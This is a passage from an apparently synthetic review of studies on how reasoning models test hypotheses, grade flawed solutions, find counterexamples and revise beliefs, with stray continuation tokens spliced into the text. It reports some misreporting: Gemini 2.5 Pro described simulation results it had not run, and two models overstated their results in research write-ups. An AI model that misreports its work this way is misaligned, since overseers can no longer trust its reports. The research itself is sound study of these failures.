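| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 33% | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73% | 80% | 52% | 54% |

Only the 8B model's gains are statistically significant (p = 0.039 and 0.041). This reverses the Blicket result, where only the 32B model improved. The larger model had less room to improve on the mathematics problems, but it is still hard to explain both results by one general skill.

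The mathematics task also omits a central part of falsification-seeking, because the software supplies the evidence against the model's answer and the model does not have to look for it. The task measures whether the model finds a different solution once it has been told that its answer was wrong. The significance tests compare final totals, which include first attempts, so they do not isolate the gain from retries.

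Shorter traces could also explain the 8B model's improvement. In the number game, the researchers limited responses to about 16,000 tokens, and Qwen3 models with thinking on averaged at least that many on AIME problems in the study by Zhu and colleagues. If the same limit applied to the mathematics test, it would have cut off many of the original model's traces before they reached an answer. A model fine-tuned on traces of fewer than 2,000 tokens might write shorter ones and finish more often. Counting unfinished answers would show whether this explains the improvement.

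### Games with equally likely rules

A model may also win because it happens to favour the kinds of rule the researchers chose. To control for this, Jhaveri and colleagues used the version of the game with a list of 12 equally likely rules. They averaged the results for each combination of model, prompt and starting triple, and found a rank correlation of 0.341 between the I:C ratio and success (p = 0.021). This correlation is weak, as the ranking on one measure accounts for about 12% of the variation in the ranking on the other. It may also arise partly because some starting triples make it easier both to think of negative tests and to find the rule.

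Comparing the prompts is more informative, because it shows what happened when the ratio changed.

| Model | I:C, plain | I:C, Think-in-Opposites | Success, plain | Success, Think-in-Opposites |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.55 | 0.92 | 69% | 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.87 | 1.91 | 79% | 79% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 2.05 | 77% | 79% |

The ratio roughly doubled in the two larger models, but their success rate hardly changed. Jhaveri and colleagues suggest that the task was too simple for the strategy to make much difference. However, the models lost about a fifth of the games, and four yes-or-no answers can in principle distinguish up to 16 rules, so better tests might have helped.

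With such a list, how much a triple reveals depends on how evenly it splits the remaining rules, not on whether it fits the current guess. A triple that fits 6 of the 12 rules gives one bit of information, while a triple that fits only one gives about 0.41 bits on average. A model that runs two negative tests for every positive one may therefore learn no more than a model that runs equal numbers of each.

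These results suggest that extra negative tests help most when a model runs very few. In the main game, Think-in-Opposites raised Qwen3-32B's ratio from 0.14 to 0.54 and its success from 41% to 61%. In the game with the list, where the ratio was already 1.00, doubling it had almost no effect. The two games differ in other ways, so this explanation is tentative.

Researchers could test this by having software choose the triples instead of the model. After each guess, the software would pick at random between a triple that fits the guess and one that breaks it (a negative test), then tell the model whether the triple fits the hidden rule. The prompt would stay the same, so a difference in success would reflect the type of test. Researchers could also vary the share of negative tests from game to game to find where they stop helping, and record how each guess relates to the hidden rule to see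 whether they help only when the guess is too narrow or partly overlaps the rule.

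## Whether the findings hold outside rule-discovery games

In the number game, software answered every test immediately, and when Jhaveri and colleagues tried their fine-tuned models on mathematics, software flagged the wrong answers. People who grade an argument, hear new evidence or plan an experiment usually have to find errors without such help. Researchers have tested models on all three activities, mostly in 2026. Two of the studies compare the same models with thinking on and off, but most of the others only describe how current models behave.

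### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, tested whether reasoning models notice bad reasoning when the final answer is right. They made 1,001 flawed solutions with right answers by altering school and competition mathematics problems or their correct solutions. For each, they removed a fact from the question that the solution relied on, shuffled the steps, deleted a necessary step, or replaced the solution with a circular one that merely asserted the answer.

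Nine reasoning models and 195 people solved problems and graded solutions from 0 to 3. Any grade below 3 counted as rejecting the solution.

| Task | People | Reasoning models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solve the problem | 81% | 95% or more |
| Accept a sound solution | 83% | 91–97% |
| Reject flawed reasoning with a wrong answer | 80% | 97% or more |
| Reject flawed reasoning with a right answer | 75% | 25–83% |

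People were about 6 points worse at the last task than at solving problems. OpenAI's o1 rejected 25% of the flawed solutions that reached the right answer, GPT-5 rejected 52%, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, rejected 83%.

The results for people and models are hard to compare directly, because the people worked only on the easier school problems and graded more harshly. They marked down 17% of the sound solutions, while the models marked down 3% to 10%. One way to adjust for harshness is to subtract the percentage of sound solutions marked down from the percentage of flawed solutions rejected. This gives 58 points for people, 42 to 48 for GPT-5 and at least 74 for Claude Fable 5. So the best model was probably a better judge than the people in the study, although it was still worse at judging solutions than at solving problems.

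The size of the gap also depends on what counts as a flaw. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The damaged solution says that 40 miles remain after the first stop and that the stops are 25 miles apart, without showing the subtraction 40 − 15. DeepSeek-R1's output mentioned the omission but described it as minor, as many teachers might. All the models did poorly on missing steps, and people did little better than chance.

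Other mistakes are harder to excuse. For example, GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a solution that derived the number of toy trucks from a made-up "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium", and it credited the student with a valid equation the student never wrote.

Sun and colleagues had another model classify the graders' traces, or summaries where the developer hides the full text, to find out how such mistakes arise. The graders often solved the problem themselves and then checked that the answers matched. Every answer was right, so that check could not expose these flaws. It resembles a positive test of a guess that is too narrow. They call this pattern of checking "answer confirmation bias", which is a different measure from the I:C ratio.

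They also tested whether the correct final answer caused the mistaken grades. They took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and added one to the final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The four models tested, all with public weights, then rejected 51% to 87% of these solutions. The answer clearly affects the verdict, but a wrong answer is also a new error, so the models may have rejected the solutions without noticing the original flaw.

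The models wrote more tokens when grading these solutions than when solving the problems, whereas people spent less time grading than solving. Long traces evidently did not prevent the mistakes. But the main comparison cannot show whether more thinking would help, because all the models ran at high effort, or whether reasoning training caused the weakness, because no instruction-tuned models were included.

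Sun and colleagues suspect that this weakness comes from training that rewards only the final answer. A model that Alibaba trained to score individual steps had a similar weakness, rejecting 94% of flawed solutions with wrong answers but only 68% of those with right answers. Their explanation may still hold, because developers often calculate a step's training score from how often a model that continues from it reaches the right answer. A capable model can correct a flawed step and still reach the right answer, so the flawed step gets a good score.

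### Finding counterexamples

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could show where a solution fails, rather than just reject it. The test used 324 incorrect programs from programming competitions. For each one, models had to produce a valid input that made the program give the wrong output, and software checked the result.

The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, succeeded on about 9% of the programs, although, judging by its competition rating, it could solve nearly half of the problems. The two rates are hard to compare directly because the researchers chose programs with subtle errors. They favoured programs that had passed the official tests but were later broken by another competitor, and they removed 58 programs that randomly generated inputs could break.

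The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 found counterexamples for 5.8% of the programs, compared with 2.4% for DeepSeek-V3. When both could run code, the rates were 8.6% and 3.7%. This suggests that something in R1's training helped, though not necessarily the reasoning stage. Another reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, found counterexamples for only 0.9% without running code, less than either of the non-reasoning models.

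Models have improved much since then. In *CodeHacker* (2026), where models also had to break incorrect programs, advanced reasoning models were much better than others at finding inputs that did so. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) gave models 200 conjectures drawn at random from recent mathematics papers. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55, and 84% of these held up when a language model reviewed them. Current models can therefore look for evidence against a claim, at least when asked whether it is true. Neither result isolates the effect of reasoning training or trace length.

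Developers can also train models directly to find counterexamples. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) used one model to generate a counterexample and another to prove formally that it worked. Fine-tuning improved both, but training the second model helped much more. The gain therefore came mostly from proving that counterexamples worked, which is only part of what the 2-4-6 task requires.

Finding an error in someone else's claim may also be easier than questioning an assumption one has already accepted. *Verification Trap* (2026) examined models that write tests for computer programs. When the prompt falsely stated that all input lists were sorted, the researchers counted the tests that contained unsorted lists, because these would expose the false statement most directly. They found that the statement had already biased the models' choice of tests. This is probably the closest parallel outside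 the games to a low I:C ratio, although the assumption came from the prompt and not from the model's own guess.

### Revising beliefs

Thinking can make a large difference when the model is given the evidence and only has to work out what follows. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) gave models general rules and then added facts one at a time. Some rules had exceptions, just as penguins are an exception to the rule that birds fly. Others were about properties that subgroups inherit from a larger group. The tests used invented words so that models could not answer from memory, and a program worked out the correct conclusion after each new fact.

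The measure of confirmation bias is the difference between a model's accuracy when new evidence supports a conclusion it believes and its accuracy when new evidence defeats that conclusion. The table gives this gap in percentage points for some of the models.

| Model | Rules with exceptions | Inherited properties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini (reasoning model) | 67 | 0 |
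| Qwen3-32B, thinking off | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 1 | 7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 9 | 25 |

The two Qwen3 rows differ only in thinking mode. Switching thinking on lowered the model's share of negative tests in the number game but almost removed the bias in this test. The results are compatible because the number game measures how a model selects evidence, while this test measures how it uses evidence it is given.

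A reasoning model can still be heavily biased, as GPT-5-mini was. When evidence defeated its conclusion, it correctly said that the evidence weakened it 95% of the time, but gave the right new answer only 20% of the time. It usually changed its answer eventually. In conversations about rules with exceptions where the correct answer changed, it kept its initial answer only 2% of the time, compared with 48% for Qwen3-32B with thinking off.

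The order of the questions also affected the gap. Models normally said first whether the conclusion held and then whether the latest fact had strengthened or weakened it. When the researchers reversed these questions, the gap for one Gemma model rose from about zero to 26 points. Qwen3-32B's near-zero gap with thinking on was measured in the normal order, so it needs to be tested with the questions reversed too.

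Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested belief revision with numbers. Their standard was Bayes' rule, under which a hypothesis gains probability in proportion to how well it predicted the result:

new probability ∝ old probability × chance of the result if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose a protein is equally likely to be type A or type B, and an experiment comes out positive for 80% of type A proteins and 20% of type B proteins. One positive result raises the probability of A from 50% to 80%, and a second, independent one raises it to 94%. A model that assigns A a 99% probability after one positive result has picked the more likely type but is far too confident.

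The models chose among six experiments to identify one of eight invented proteins, and also played a version of Twenty Questions about animals. With thinking off, they soon departed from Bayes' rule. By the end, every model assigned the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points below an ideal player's. With thinking on, all three models that offered both modes improved greatly, and Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal player throughout the protein task.

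This is good evidence that a trace helps models use evidence, since the weights stayed the same, but weaker evidence that it helps them choose tests. The protein task had six turns and six experiments, so a model could run every experiment, and its final score probably depended mostly on how it combined the results. As in the number game, the models wrote out no reasoning with thinking off.

Longer traces were not always useful, because the models often reached the correct probabilities and then checked them again for thousands of tokens. In a harder version that required computer simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the problem but sometimes reported results from simulations it had not run. It matched the ideal player once it could run Python code, which supplied the missing calculation more reliably than a longer trace could have.

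### Traces of research agents

Scientific research involves both choosing tests and revising beliefs. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific areas. The tasks included identifying dissolved metals, working out the structure of a molecule and running simulations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled each hypothesis, test, piece of evidence and change of belief in a sample of the runs, and marked how they were connected.

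| Pattern | Share of traces |
| --- | --- |
| The agent ignored evidence it had gathered | 68% |
| The agent stated a hypothesis without testing it | 53% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent revised a belief after a refutation | 26% |
| Several independent tests supported one hypothesis | 7% |

The agents ignored evidence less often in tasks that required them to form hypotheses (60%) than in routine procedures (82%), but they left more hypotheses untested (63%).

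The 26% is a share of all traces, including those in which no result contradicted the agent, so it is not the chance that an agent changes its mind when a result proves it wrong. If a simulation works as planned, the agent may have nothing to revise. About 29% of traces contained any update, so most of the traces with an update included one that followed a refutation. Dividing the number of revisions by the number of refutations would give a much better measure of how agents respond to contrary evidence.

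The study also cannot isolate the effect of reasoning training, because its three models differ in many ways. In the study, stronger models wrote down more hypotheses and evidence but connected them in much the same way. In tasks that depended on hypotheses, giving an agent the first steps of a successful run did not help much, and it needed nearly the whole run before its results improved.

Some agents may revise their beliefs without recording the change. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) found that an agent following a plan moved from hypotheses to tests and evidence but never explicitly updated a belief. When the researchers required it to record its beliefs and the evidence for each change, it completed the full cycle, including belief updates. The requirement may have improved the agent's reasoning or only made existing reasoning visible. Comparing the quality of the final conclusions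 would help show which.

### Choosing and judging experiments

Despite these weaknesses, current models can be very efficient at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had models design experiments and interpret the results on eight AI research tasks, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

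The tasks give quick, easily checked results, so a model soon learns when an idea has failed. A model might also do well because its first ideas are good, without looking for evidence against them. The study is strong evidence that models have become better experimenters, but successive models differ in much more than their reasoning training or trace length.

Models did worse when they had to invent a method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models tried to match a recent training method that they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, after experiments that cost thousands of dollars. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. They may have failed to look for errors, or they may have found the weaknesses and described the results too favourably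 anyway. Only the first would be a failure of testing, and the write-ups alone cannot show which happened.

Models also have trouble judging an experiment before anyone has run it. In *Tampered ML*, Claude Opus 5 chose the sound design over the flawed one in both presentation orders for 77.9% of 1,858 pairs. Human reviewers estimated that only 86% of the pairs were valid, so some of the shortfall may come from the questions. But the models' explanations also showed that they sometimes preferred a flawed design because it was more detailed or followed common practice. In one explanation, a model excused an information leak because the proposal disclosed it.

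*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose between proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, while the estimated agreement among people was 77%. With so few pairs, 60% is only weak evidence that the model does better than guessing. The researchers' preferences also depend on more than whether a design is sound, so a model could find every methodological error and still disagree with them about which project is worth doing.
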